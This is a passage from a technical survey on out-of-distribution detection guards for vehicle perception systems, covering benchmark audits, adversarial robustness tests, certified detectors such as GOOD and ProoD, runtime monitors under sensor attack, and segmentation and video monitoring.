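| CIFAR-100 | 83% | 65% | 39% | 89% |
| Infographics | 87% | 100% | 81% | 49% |
| Mean of 16 | 55.8% | 51.3% | 34.9% | 36.5% |
| Worst of 16 | 98% | 100% | 96% | 89% |

NegLabel had the lowest FPR95 of these four detectors on ImageNet and the highest on CIFAR-100. Mahalanobis distance had the best mean of all seven detectors, but it accepted 96% of the novel images when ImageNet was the familiar set. Every detector accepted more than 80% of the novel images on at least one data set. In a separate comparison, replacing CLIP with other vision-language models changed which of five detectors was best in 7 of 13 domains.

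De la Jara and colleagues attribute the reversals to the information each score uses. MCM measures how far the best match stands out from the others, which works for ImageNet photographs. CLIP matches a satellite image only weakly to every class name, so no match stands out even when the image is familiar. Scores that use the absolute strength of the match do better on these images.

The audit covers vision-language detectors that were not trained on the familiar classes, so it does not directly show that rankings reverse for ordinary classifiers. Most of the domains also shared one pool of OOD images, and the group did not remove images that matched a domain's own classes, so some of the accepted images were probably accepted correctly. Even so, differences such as 96% versus 0% for the same method are too large to ignore when choosing a detector for a runway camera.

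The Complementary Evidence Guard converts three measurements into percentiles of familiar data and uses the lowest, so one unusual value is enough to flag an image. On five tasks, it lowered MCM's average FPR95 from 42.6% to 30.5%, though the rule was developed on smaller versions of the same tasks. When transferred to two other vision-language models, the guard still improved MCM's averages but worsened five of the ten results on individual tasks.

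### A trained class among the novelties

Balachandran, an independent researcher, published a second audit in the same month. It began with an AUROC of 0.326 on a benchmark of scanned documents. Chance level is 0.5, so a score this low means the detector tended to rank novel documents as more familiar than familiar ones.

The detector was working correctly. The test treated memos as the novel class, but the network had trained on memos, and the detector's fitting data included them. After Balachandran deleted memos from the training data, retrained the network and refitted the detector, the AUROC on memos rose to 0.911. Using advertisements as the novel class instead, which had never been in the training data, gave an AUROC of 0.936 without retraining.

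This kind of leak makes a detector look worse than it is, and an engineer could easily make the mistake of reversing its score. That would turn 0.326 into 0.674, which looks respectable, but the resulting guard would flag the most typical inputs.

Balachandran proposes a test for the leak that takes little compute. It compares a supervised classifier, which has labels for the supposedly novel class, with ordinary detectors fitted to familiar data. A leak is likely if the supervised AUROC is at least 0.95 while the best ordinary detector stays below 0.65. A trained class is easy to separate with labels because the network learned to separate it, but a detector whose fitting data contain that class scores it as familiar.

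In controlled tests, the rule caught 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and raised one false alarm on 32 clean splits. All 52 cases came from four trained networks, so they are far from independent. The rule flagged one of 24 standard pairs of image data sets, a CIFAR-100 network tested on CIFAR-10, which is a hard pair with no leak. The audit found no sign of leaks in the usual image benchmarks, but it did not cover ImageNet-scale tests.

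A more reliable version of the test removes the suspect class from the data used to fit the detector, leaves the network unchanged, and measures AUROC again. A large rise suggests a leak. This version flagged none of the 20 clean controls.

### A test procedure for a guard

These results suggest how an engineer could test a novelty guard for the taxiing aircraft.

1. List the near conditions that the safety analysis considers plausible, such as dusk, drizzle, worn paint and an unfamiliar runway. For each recorded image, note whether the perception error exceeds the proof's bound of 1.3 m or 7 degrees. An accurate estimate in drizzle belongs on the acceptable side of the test.
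2. Divide the recordings by condition and location, keeping all frames from one runway or one shower together. Random division of frames would put nearly identical images on both sides.
3. Hold out each condition in turn from the network's training, the detector's fitting data and the calibration set. This requires one retraining per condition. If that costs too much, remove the condition only from the fitting data and label the result as optimistic.
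4. Choose the score and its settings on one designated validation condition, and never change them after seeing the test conditions.
5. Fix the threshold on separate familiar images at the false-alarm rate that the operator can tolerate. Benchmarks usually set the 95% threshold on the test images themselves, which a vehicle in service cannot do.
6. Report false acceptances and false alarms for each condition, and give the worst condition first.

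Lee and Kang give a reason for the limit in step 4. Choosing a single constant on OpenOOD's designated validation set did not inflate the results. But when they fitted a linear classifier to CIFAR-100 features, its AUROC was 0.945 on the dataset it had trained against and 0.747 on a dataset it had not, below the 0.808 that the score reached with no fitting. Engineers who have recorded a few novel conditions may do better to use them to choose one setting than to train a detector on them.

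The worst condition needs enough images for its miss rate to be meaningful. If the guard flags all of 20 independent images from one condition, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. For a condition with few recordings, the report should therefore give this upper limit instead of a miss rate of zero.

Several mistakes distort the result, and they do not all distort it in the same direction.

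| Mistake | Effect on the measured score |
|---|---|
| Fitting the detector to part of the OOD set used for the test | Inflates it |
| Pre-training the network on the supposedly unknown classes | Inflates it |
| Taking novel images from a different camera or website | Can inflate it, because the detector may react to the source |
| Reporting the best of many scores on each test set | Inflates it |
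| Averaging far sets with near ones | Hides the weak result |
| Leaving familiar objects in the novel set | Lowers it |
| Designating a trained class as novel | Lowers it, sometimes below chance |

Duplicate images are another problem. De la Jara and colleagues found the same photograph of an igloo in both the ImageNet validation set and Places, a collection that older tests treat as far-distribution. The two files differ only in compression, but those tests count one as familiar and the other as novel.

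The engineer also needs a way to measure how close new inputs are to the training data without using a detector. Balachandran reported that the gap between supervised and unsupervised detection widens as novel inputs get closer to the training data, with a correlation of −0.79, but later retracted the claim. The measure of closeness was itself a detector's score, which made the argument circular. With an independent measure, the correlation was −0.035. On a runway, physical quantities such as rainfall, light level or distance from the recorded stretch can serve as an independent measure.

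## Testing on inputs altered by an adversary

The tests described so far used unaltered novel images from cameras or websites. An adversary can instead alter an image slightly until the guard makes a mistake. These tests are useful even for a vehicle that nobody attacks, because they measure how small a change can make the novelty score wrong.

### Errors an adversary can cause

| Original image | Effect of the alteration | Result |
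|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Raises the novelty score | False alarm |
| Unfamiliar | Lowers the novelty score | False acceptance |
| Familiar | Makes the network wrong but keeps the novelty score low | False acceptance |

False acceptances threaten the vehicle's safety, while false alarms mainly make it less available, though a needless stop can also be dangerous. For the taxiing aircraft, an adversary could slightly alter an ordinary runway image so that the estimated offset shifts by more than 1.3 m and the guard still accepts the image.

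Testers usually limit the alteration so that a person would still see the same scene. The limit ε is the largest change allowed to any pixel, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). At ε = 8/255, each pixel can change by up to 8 of 255 brightness steps. They search within that limit for the most damaging alteration, usually with full access to the network. The result depends heavily on whether the search targets the classifier's answer, the novelty score or both.

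### Attacks on the novelty score

Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, attacked the novelty score itself. They tested standard detectors and several that earlier papers had presented as robust, with perturbations of up to ε = 8/255. The table gives some of their AUROC figures, averaged over eight outside datasets, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar set.

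| Detector | No alteration | Familiar images altered | Outside images altered | Both altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, softmax baseline | 0.975 | 0.448 | 0.172 | 0.002 |
| Vision transformer, Mahalanobis | 0.995 | 0.136 | 0.495 | 0.000 |
| ALOE, trained on altered familiar and outside images | 0.843 | 0.664 | 0.538 | 0.287 |
| ATD, the group's own method | 0.943 | 0.837 | 0.862 | 0.693 |

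Almost every earlier detector did worse than chance when the adversary altered both sets of images, a harsher test than most guards would face. If engineers set the threshold on unaltered images, the false acceptance rate depends only on the altered outside images. With only those images altered, the strongest earlier defence reached 0.648, which is still poor.

The columns also show that a detector's robustness to one error is a poor guide to its robustness to the other. Mahalanobis distance is more robust than the softmax baseline when an adversary disguises outside images, but much less robust when the adversary tries to cause false alarms.

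ATD trains a separate network to distinguish familiar features from outside ones, using altered images of both kinds and artificially generated outside features. Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked it with 100 search steps, compared with 10 for the other detectors, so the comparison does not favour their method. A different attack could still produce worse results for ATD than those reported.

The same study shows that an attack on the classifier is a weak test of the detector, and vice versa. OSAD, an earlier defence, was originally tested only with attacks on its classifier. Its AUROC was 0.813 under such an attack but fell to 0.544 when the attack targeted the detector. Classifier accuracy was 41.9% under the attack on the classifier and 77.7% under the attack on the detector.

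### Attacks that ignore the guard

Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-Hoc OOD Detectors*, tested 16 detectors that work on an already trained classifier. They altered familiar images to make the classifier mislabel them, then measured whether each detector could tell the altered images from the originals. The table gives AUROC for five of the detectors on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The one-step and many-step searches could change each pixel by at most 4/255. The patch attack could change a small area of the image without any limit, so its alterations were visible.

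| Score | One search step | Smallest change that fools the classifier | Many search steps | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 0.705 | 0.608 | 0.041 | 0.222 |
| Energy | 0.744 | 0.638 | 0.001 | 0.106 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.684 | 0.581 | 0.557 | 0.484 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.733 | 0.651 | 0.952 | 0.510 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.529 | 0.492 | 0.9995 | 0.900 |

An AUROC of 0.001 means that the energy score rated nearly every altered image as more familiar than nearly every original. This is probably because the many-step search keeps raising the wrong class's logit after the classifier's output has changed, until that logit is very high. The search for the smallest change stops near the boundary between two classes, where the classifier's confidence is low and a confidence score is more likely to detect the alteration. Someone who tried only the weaker attacks would have concluded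 that the energy score offered some protection.

Mahalanobis distance detected the many-step attack almost perfectly but did no better than chance against the two subtler ones. Even that success is weak evidence, because none of these attacks tried to evade the detector. Lorenz and colleagues recommend four levels of testing: strong attacks, realistic models and data, a countermeasure against the attack, and finally attacks adapted to the detector. They do not regard resistance to adaptive attacks as the ultimate goal for OOD detectors, but the adaptive test is the relevant one for a guard that has to withstand a deliberate attacker.

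### Why weak tests overstate robustness

*TriScore* (October 2026) reports an adaptive test of its own detector, which combines the energy score with other signals. The test searches for altered images that the classifier gets wrong and the detector accepts, and a weight λ sets how much evading the detector counts. The table gives the share of images for which the search achieved both, with the detector's threshold set to give a 5% false-alarm rate.

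| Network | λ = 0 (ignores the detector) | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.0% | 96.0% | 95.3% | 24.2% |
| RegNet | 44.7% | 97.2% | 97.1% | 14.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | 33.2% | 82.4% | 86.5% | 20.2% |
| Swin-T | 16.3% | 98.9% | 99.3% | 21.6% |

Swin-T is the safest of the four networks against the attack that ignores the detector, but the least safe against the best adaptive attack. Testing only λ = 4 would also have given a reassuring result, probably because a search that puts so much weight on evasion often leaves the classifier's answer correct. The tester therefore has to try several weights and report the worst result. The same altered images also evaded the softmax baseline, maximum logit and energy scores at least 99% of the time, although the search had not targeted those scores. *TriScore* concludes that its detector is not robust to this attack.

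Training a detector to resist attacks can make it harder to test. Bitterwolf and colleagues note that such training can leave the network's output completely flat around an outside image. A search that follows the slope of the output then returns the image almost unchanged, so a vulnerable detector appears robust. To avoid this, they started the search from many points and also tried alterations found on other networks. With similar precautions, Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, found that two published defences, ATOM and ACET, were much less robust than their reported results suggested.

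### Training on altered images

Training against attacks helps if it covers the right images. The usual methods of making a classifier robust alter only the familiar examples during training. *HALO* (2025) uses an example of points in a plane, with two regions of familiar classes and two of outside examples, to argue that robust detection also requires training on altered outside examples.

Training a detector on altered images improves detection under attack but weakens it on unaltered images. In the CIFAR-10 novelty test in *RODEO* (2025), the detector scored 93.1 out of 100 on unaltered images after ordinary training and 0.0 under a 1,000-step attack. After training on altered images, it scored 87.4 and 70.2. Replacing the paper's generated outside examples with random noise also cut the scores, to 64.4 and 15.2. On MVTec-AD, a collection of photographs of manufacturing defects, the detector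 scored only 61.5 without an attack and 14.9 with one, even with the generated examples.

All these figures come from specific attacks, and a stronger attack could lower them further. Some researchers therefore calculate a lower bound that holds for any attack of a given size.

### GOOD: a certified limit on confidence

GOOD, a method by Bitterwolf and colleagues, limits how confident a classifier can become on any image within ε of a given out-of-distribution image. It uses interval bound propagation, which starts with the range of values each pixel could take and works out the range for each neuron, layer by layer. Cheng's monitor uses the same kind of calculation to prevent false alarms near training images.

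Let u_kl be the resulting upper limit on f_k − f_l, the amount by which the logit of class k can exceed that of class l, with u_kk = 0. Then for every image x′ within ε of the outside image,

max_k p_k(x′) ≤ max_k 1 / Σ_l e^{−u_kl}

With ten classes, if no logit can exceed another by more than 1, the confidence cannot exceed 0.23. If the limit is 5, the confidence could reach 0.94, which makes the certificate almost useless. GOOD therefore trains the network to keep these limits small around out-of-distribution images. In one example, the input to a CIFAR-10 network is an image of a chimpanzee, which belongs to none of its classes, and the certificate guarantees a confidence below 22.7% at ε = 0.01.

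The ranges are often wider than necessary because the calculation treats neurons as if they varied independently. If two neurons both equal x, and x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, their difference is always 0, but the calculation gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. These errors accumulate with depth, so GOOD works only with fairly shallow networks.

To summarise the certificates, the group calculated a guaranteed AUROC, which compares each familiar image's confidence with the highest confidence that the certificate allows near each outside image. The results depended greatly on the task:

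- With house numbers as the familiar set and ε = 0.03, the guaranteed AUROC was at least 0.973 on all four outside datasets, and the classifier was 96.3% accurate.
- With handwritten digits as the familiar set and letters as the outside one, the ordinary AUROC was 0.990 but the guaranteed AUROC was 0.033. The limit here was much looser, at ε = 0.3.
- With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set, CIFAR-100 as the outside one and ε = 0.01, the guaranteed AUROC was 0.542 and the ordinary AUROC was only 0.700.

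The ordinary AUROC on CIFAR-10 was low because some of the outside training images, which came from the web collection 80 Million Tiny Images, still showed CIFAR-10 classes. Forcing low confidence on all the outside images therefore also lowered the network's confidence on familiar ones. When GOOD enforced the certificate on only the easiest 80% of outside images, the ordinary AUROC rose to 0.856 and the guaranteed AUROC fell to 0.423.

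### ProoD: a certified detector beside an ordinary classifier

Meinke and colleagues' method, ProoD, avoids the restriction to shallow classifiers by certifying a separate five-layer network, called a discriminator. The discriminator estimates p_in(x), the probability that the image is familiar. ProoD combines it with an ordinary classifier that has K classes:

p(y|x) = p_in(x) · p(y|x, familiar) + (1 − p_in(x)) / K

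If the discriminator considers the image unfamiliar, every class gets a probability near 1/K, whatever the classifier's answer. Since the classifier's own probability can never exceed 1, the combined confidence within ε of x is at most

1/K + ((K − 1)/K) · max p_in(x′)

For ten classes and a certified maximum p_in of 0.2, the limit is 0.28. Only the small discriminator needs a certificate, so the classifier can be any depth.

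The discriminator's training treats familiar and outside images as equally common, which tends to make p_in too low on familiar images. ProoD corrects this by adding a constant Δ to the discriminator's logit. For CIFAR-10, Δ = 3, which corresponds to assuming that familiar images are about 20 times as common as outside ones. But the correction weakens the certificate. In the example above, it would raise the maximum p_in from 0.2 to 0.83 and the limit on confidence from 0.28 to 0.85.

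The table gives the results for CIFAR-10 with images of house numbers as the outside set and ε = 0.01, or about two and a half brightness steps per pixel. Meinke and colleagues retrained all the methods on the same outside images, which partly explains why GOOD's accuracy is lower than the 90.1% in its original paper.

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, strongest attack found | Guaranteed AUROC |
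|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 95.0% | 0.938 | 0.003 | 0 |
| Outlier exposure | 94.9% | 0.973 | 0.000 | 0 |
| ATOM | 93.6% | 0.944 | 0.241 | 0 |
| ACET | 93.4% | 0.993 | 0.046 | 0 |
| GOOD (80% of outside images) | 87.4% | 0.908 | 0.768 | 0.434 |
| ProoD | 95.0% | 0.983 | 0.541 | 0.533 |
| ProoD's discriminator alone | – | 0.726 | 0.664 | 0.656 |

ProoD loses almost no accuracy or ordinary detection performance. Its guaranteed AUROC is close to its AUROC under the strongest attack, so a better proof technique would add very little. But the guarantee is weak. A guard that raised alarms at random would have an AUROC of 0.5 however the image was altered. ProoD's guaranteed 0.533 is barely better, and with CIFAR-100 as the familiar set the guarantee was only 0.197. With higher-resolution animal photographs as the familiar set, the guarantees were somewhat better, from 0.575 to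 0.674 against flowers, aircraft and cars.

ProoD also avoids overconfidence far from the training data, which Hein and colleagues proved occurs in ordinary ReLU networks. The last hidden layer of its discriminator outputs only nonnegative values, and ProoD forces every weight after that layer to be negative. As an input moves far from the training data, those values grow, so the logit falls without limit and p_in approaches 0. The combined confidence then approaches 1/K. The proof needs one condition on the network, which held in every case the group checked.

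### What a certificate leaves out

The certificates of GOOD and ProoD apply to small changes around particular out-of-distribution images. They do not cover altered in-distribution images, which Meinke and colleagues exclude because making a network robust to them usually reduces its accuracy. An adversary could therefore still alter a normal runway image to shift the network's estimate beyond the proof's bound.

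The certificates also give no assurance about new kinds of object. If the network is confident about an unaltered picture of a new kind of object, such as a deer, the certificate around that picture can only show that its confidence may be high. The good guarantees on datasets absent from training are evidence that the method generalises, but they do not prove that it will work on another dataset.

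A third omission is performance at a fixed threshold, which a guard needs in order to accept or reject each image. Meinke and colleagues found that no method of the time, including theirs, could certify a useful limit on false acceptances at the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images. AUROC does not show this because it averages over all thresholds.

Physical changes to a scene are rarely small in every pixel. Rain, a shadow or a strip of tape across the centre line can change some pixels by far more than 0.01. An attacker who can write to the camera feed does not need to keep the changes small and could replace the whole picture. Pixel limits are therefore better for measuring how unstable a detector is than for describing what an attacker would do.

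Another form of certificate limits the total change to the image instead of the largest change to one pixel. *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2023) builds on randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an image and counts the network's answers. The more often the network gives the same answer, the larger the change that the certificate covers. A diffusion model cleans each noisy copy first, so the network needs no special training. But the repeated evaluations may be too slow for a guard that processes ten frames a second, and the certificate covers only limited changes to individual images.

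### When an adversary controls the guard's inputs

A calibrated miss rate of 5% applies to failures that resemble the recorded ones. An adversary can look for the failures that the guard misses and produce only those, so the miss rate no longer limits the risk. In *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, Al-Eryani (2026) works out what remains of a safety guarantee in this situation. He studies mobile networks that use the Simplex design, in which a monitor switches from a learned controller to a verified fallback. The monitor relies partly on reports from handsets, which an attacker may own.

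A monitor can allow for random error because it leaves a statistical trace, but a deliberate attack can make a safe state and an unsafe state produce exactly the same measurements. If two sensors measure a taxiing aircraft's offset from the centre line and report 0 m and 5 m, and an adversary may control one of them, the aircraft could be on the centre line or 5 m from it, and no computation on the two readings can determine which. If three sensors report 0 m, 0 m and 5 m, and the adversary controls at most one, the offset must be 0 m.

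Al-Eryani's theorem generalises this. It assumes noise-free measurements, an instant switch, and a learned controller that can steer the system into the ambiguous states. Under these assumptions, a monitor that interrupts only when the system has actually left its normal region can guarantee safety against q corrupted channels if and only if the state can still be determined after removing any 2q channels. The number is 2q because the monitor has to distinguish between two explanations, one in which the adversary corrupted one set of q channels and one in which it corrupted a different set.

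When this condition fails, the monitor cannot provide both safety and availability. Al-Eryani simulated one attack against several monitors, with the safe limit on the deviation set to 1.

| Monitor's rule | Largest deviation | Fallback takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Trust one possible state, which the adversary can select | 52.9 | Never |
| Use an ordinary least-squares estimate | 0.77 | Step 14 |
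| Switch whenever the possible states disagree | 0.23 | Step 5 |
| Switch if any possible state is too close to the limit | 0.58 | Step 13 |

The last rule is the best compromise because the true state is always among the possible ones, so the system stays safe. Measurement noise weakens this guarantee slightly, since the monitor may wrongly discard the true state. The monitor must also project its estimate forward to the present. Without that step, the deviation reached 18.5 under the same rule. An adversary can still force the fallback at will, so the attack reduces availability instead of safety.

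Adding measurements that the adversary cannot influence helps far more than adding vulnerable ones. In a simulated network with six handset channels, a monitor with two trusted counters inside the base station could tolerate one corrupted channel. With three trusted counters, it could tolerate all six being corrupted, because the counters alone determined the state.

Applying this logic to a camera guard is an inference, since the study models a small linear network and no cameras. A novelty score and the perception network usually read the same image, so an adversary who controls the image controls the input to both. If the adversary replaced the feed with a recording of an aircraft on the centre line, every frame would look familiar and every estimate would be correct for the recording, wherever the real aircraft was. In a similar result, Al-Eryani proves that monitors cannot tolerate even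 one corrupted channel if they read only messages from the software agents they supervise.

Checking that the images come from the real camera would not solve the problem either, because a false line painted on the runway would pass that check. The guard needs a measurement from a source the adversary cannot alter, such as the aircraft's wheel sensors or an independent position fix. This measurement can be less precise than the camera's. Al-Eryani shows that the monitor needs only enough information to determine whether the system is on the safe side of the limit. In his network, this weaker requirement raised the tolerable number of corrupted channels from one to as many as three.

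His attack also requires precise knowledge of the system. When the attacker's model was off by 1%, the attack left detectable traces in 92% of trials, and when it was off by 0.5%, in 76%. An attacker's uncertainty about the system therefore often exposes the attack, but not reliably enough for a proof to assume that it will.

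## Monitoring object detection, segmentation and video

Most of the tests so far measured whether a guard could spot a photograph that an image classifier has no label for. Vehicles rely more on object detectors, which draw boxes around things and name them, segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel, and state estimators, which return numbers such as a distance. A vehicle's camera also supplies a stream of images, so a guard can use earlier frames to judge the current one.

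### Objects that get no box

An object detector typically proposes many boxes, each with a class and a confidence, and discards those below a confidence cut-off. The usual monitor computes a novelty score for each remaining box, much as a guard on a classifier does for a whole image. Suppose the cut-off is 0.3 and the camera sees a deer, which is not among the detector's classes. If every box around the deer has a confidence below 0.3, the detector discards them all and the monitor computes no novelty score for the deer.

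| What the detector does | Output | Can a score per box flag it? |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes the deer for a known class | "Cow", confidence 0.81 | Yes, if the box looks unusual |
| Is unsure | A box at 0.22, which the cut-off removes | Only if the guard reads the discarded boxes |
| Treats the deer as background | Nothing | No |

Training can teach an object detector to ignore unfamiliar objects, because everything without a label counts as background. If unlabelled deer appear in the training images, the network learns to ignore deer. To catch an object the detector ignores, the guard has to examine the pixels, the whole image or data from another sensor.

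*Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection* (2026) argues that better scoring functions and adjusted thresholds have brought only incremental gains for object detectors. It also finds that up to 13% of the objects in the usual OOD test sets conflict with the sets' intended design. If those objects belong to known classes, these test sets have the same flaw as some ImageNet test sets. *OpenAD*, a newer test set for 3D object detectors, labels uncommon objects in 2,000 scenarios from five driving datasets.

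A detector can also miss objects from classes it was trained on, for example in fog. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) examines whether a separate confidence cut-off for each weather condition can recover them, with a bound on the expected fraction of missed objects. A lower cut-off keeps more real objects but also more false detections. The approach is limited by scarce data. Foggy Driving, one of the real test sets, has only 101 images, and by the ranking argument behind conformal calibration, that many images cannot support a miss target below 1/102, or about 1%. The bound also covers only labelled objects, so failing to detect an unlabelled deer would not count as a miss.

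### Flagging pixels

A segmentation network must assign some class to the deer's pixels, so a monitor always has an output to score. The simplest monitor computes a softmax or energy score for each pixel, producing a novelty map. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, by Shoeb et al., reviews this and other approaches to finding obstacles on the road. Some methods rebuild the image and flag regions where the result differs from the original. JSRNet, which engineers can add to an existing segmentation network, learns only what the road looks like. DOoD scores each pixel with a diffusion model.

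The two usual test sets are the Obstacle Track of SegmentMeIfYouCan and a version of Lost and Found, a collection of real road hazards such as traffic cones and lost cargo. *AD4AD* (Genilotti, Stropeni and colleagues, April 2026) added a benchmark of visual anomaly detectors for driving.

False alarms are harder to control for pixels than for whole images. A 2048 × 1024 image has about 2.1 million pixels, so a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar pixels wrongly flags about 105,000 in an image with no unknown objects. An obstacle of 30 × 30 pixels covers only 900. Researchers therefore often report average precision, the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high only if the detector separates the few unknown pixels from the many familiar ones.

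A guard also has to turn the map into one decision, such as raising an alarm when a large enough flagged region lies on the road. Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, consider false alarms the main obstacle to using pixel methods in vehicles. They illustrate this with Mask2Anomaly, a leading method on SegmentMeIfYouCan, but show only a few selected images and give no false-alarm rate.

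### Pretrained encoders as input monitors

Keser and colleagues instead give each image a single score using a vision foundation model, a network already trained on a very large and varied set of images. The monitor uses this model to convert the perception system's training images into feature vectors, fits a density model to them, and flags new images whose feature vectors have low density. It doesn't use the perception network itself, so it also works when a supplier provides that network as a closed unit.

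The study, first posted in January 2025 and presented at BMVC that year, compares four families of encoder: CLIP, DINO, DINOv2 and Grounding DINO, a detector that finds objects described in text. It combines them with five density models. Two use cosine similarity to the training features, and the others are a one-class support vector machine, a mixture of normal distributions and a normalizing flow.

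The normalizing flow worked best with Grounding DINO. It learns a reversible function g that turns the training features into values that follow a standard normal distribution. The novelty score of a feature vector f is

s(f) = −log N(g(f)) − log |det J|

where N is the standard normal density and J is the matrix of derivatives of g, which accounts for how much g stretches or compresses the space. Each layer of the flow splits the vector into halves f₁ and f₂, leaves f₁ alone and replaces f₂ with f₂·e^{a(f₁)} + b(f₁), where a and b are small neural networks. For example, with a = −0.69 and b = −1, the vector (1, 3) becomes (1, 0.5) and scores 3.2, while (1, 9) becomes (1, 3.5) and scores 9.2.

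Keser and colleagues treated Cityscapes, a set of street scenes from German cities, as the familiar data. The table gives FPR95 for whole images. Its first three rows use a segmentation network trained on Cityscapes. GradNorm is a score computed from that network's gradients.

| Monitor | Real road hazards | Objects painted into Cityscapes | Dense synthetic fog | Synthetic raindrops on the lens |
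|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 97% | 97% | 99% | 99% |
| Nearest neighbour | 78% | 91% | 88% | 94% |
| GradNorm | 43% | 94% | 6% | 0% |
| ImageNet Swin-B with flow | 44% | 53% | 35% | 5% |
| Grounding DINO Swin-B with flow | 16% | 2% | 0% | 2% |

The last monitor is impressive on both semantic and covariate shifts, but the comparison favours it because the segmentation network uses a ResNet-50, a smaller design than Swin-B. With a ResNet-50 from CLIP, the flow accepted 52%, 57%, 53% and 16% of the images in the four tests, and it did worse than GradNorm on fog. The best density model also depended on the encoder. With the largest CLIP ResNet, a mixture of normal distributions accepted 23% of the real hazards and a flow accepted 37%.

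The results on real weather are less uniform. For these tests, Keser and colleagues added clear-weather images from ACDC, a set of real driving scenes, to the familiar data. Grounding DINO with a flow accepted 8% of the foggy images, 2% of those taken at night, 4% of the snowy ones and 35% of the rainy ones. The rainy images mostly show wet roads after the rain has stopped, a subtler change than drops on the lens. The monitor also accepted 36% of images with light synthetic fog but none with dense fog.

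Missing light fog may be acceptable if the perception network still works in it. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) finds that fog detection improves as the fog degrades segmentation more, and it describes poor detection of light fog as unavoidable because such images hardly differ from clear ones. However, this correlation is across conditions, and a guard has to be right about individual images.

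Keser and colleagues tested the link between novelty and errors more directly by running three Cityscapes-trained segmentation networks on driving scenes from India. They ranked the images by novelty and kept the most familiar 75%, 50% and 25%. They scored segmentation by mean intersection over union, which divides the overlap between predicted and true regions by the total area they cover and averages over classes. One network's score rose from 43.6% on all the images to 44.7%, 46.9% and 49.4% on these subsets. The other two networks' scores also rose at each step.

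The images flagged as most novel contained more errors on average. But discarding three-quarters of the images gained less than six percentage points, and the remaining quarter was still poorly segmented. The monitor accepted none of the Indian images at the FPR95 threshold, so a guard using that threshold would have rejected even the quarter that the test kept. The experiment therefore tests how well the monitor ranks unfamiliar images against one another, not how many errors pass an alarm threshold.

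A test of more types of detector, presented at the AST 2026 conference, gave broadly similar results. It compared nine detectors on simulated and real driving images. The researchers generated the unfamiliar images automatically, using three weather transformations and four adversarial attacks. Distance-based detectors performed best overall, closely followed by density models, while detectors based on reconstruction or on generative adversarial networks varied more between conditions. Because the test altered familiar scenes, it shows little about how detectors handle new kinds of object. The inconsistency of reconstruction-based detectors matters in practice because earlier work, described in *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (2024), used reconstruction error as a safety mechanism in an automotive safety case.

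### Estimators without classes, and evidence from several frames

A state estimator produces no class probabilities or logits, so its monitor usually scores the image or the network's features. *Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2022) describes such a monitor for a simulated emergency-braking system. No standard test set exists for this task, so Cai and Koutsoukos created one in the driving simulator CARLA.

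In the setup, a car travelling at 90 to 100 km/h approaches a stopped car from about 100 m away. A network estimates the distance from each camera image, 20 times a second, and a controller brakes to stop 1 to 3 m short of the stopped car. The 8,160 training images cover rain levels from 0 to 20 on a scale from 0 to 100. On test images from that range, the average error was 0.56 m. In one test where the rain grew heavier, the error reached almost 9 m and the cars collided.

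Judging each frame separately produces many false alarms, so Cai and Koutsoukos combine evidence from several. One version of their monitor works as follows:

1. A network called a deep SVDD, trained to map familiar images close to a fixed point, scores each frame by its squared distance from that point.
2. The monitor converts the score to a conformal p-value, using 2,040 held-out familiar images.
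3. It combines the p-values of the last N frames into one number, M = ∫₀¹ Π_k (ε p_k^{ε−1}) dε, which grows when many of them are small.
4. It raises an alarm when M exceeds a threshold.

With a window of N = 10, the logarithm of M is −1.6 if all the p-values are 0.5, 3.6 if they are all 0.1, and 19 if they are all 0.01. One of the thresholds used with this window was 14, which I take to apply to the logarithm.

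If one of the ten frames has a p-value of 0.5, the other nine must each have a p-value of 0.01 to trigger an alarm, so an alarm takes at least 0.45 seconds.

If the p-values were independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, M would average 1, and its logarithm would exceed 14 in fewer than one window in a million. Video frames are not independent, as Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledge. They chose the window length by checking how quickly the correlation between frames fades, but one odd object can still produce a run of low p-values.

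Their other version uses a variational autoencoder, which can rebuild the same image in slightly different ways. It computes M from N reconstructions of a single frame and accumulates the results over time:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + log M_t − δ)

The constant δ keeps S near zero on familiar images. With δ = 6 and a threshold of 156, each frame with log M = 19 adds 13 to S, so the alarm comes at the 13th frame. In one run on familiar images, a speed-limit sign that the autoencoder reconstructed badly raised S for a while. Weighting each pixel by its influence on the distance estimate reduced this effect but also delayed the alarms.

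Cai and Koutsoukos simulated 200 approaches, 108 in familiar conditions and 92 in which the rain level rose above 20. Across the settings in their main comparison, the monitors raised zero to two false alarms and detected all 92 approaches with heavier rain. They took an average of 12 to 24 frames, or 0.6 to 1.2 seconds, to raise an alarm after the rain passed 20. A car at 100 km/h travels 17 to 33 m in that time.

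The false-alarm figures cover little driving. If the familiar runs each lasted about 7 seconds, like the one illustrated in the paper, the 108 runs total less than 13 minutes. Zero false alarms in that time is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate as high as about 14 an hour. Cai and Koutsoukos also searched for settings that gave few false alarms and short delays, which probably makes the results optimistic.

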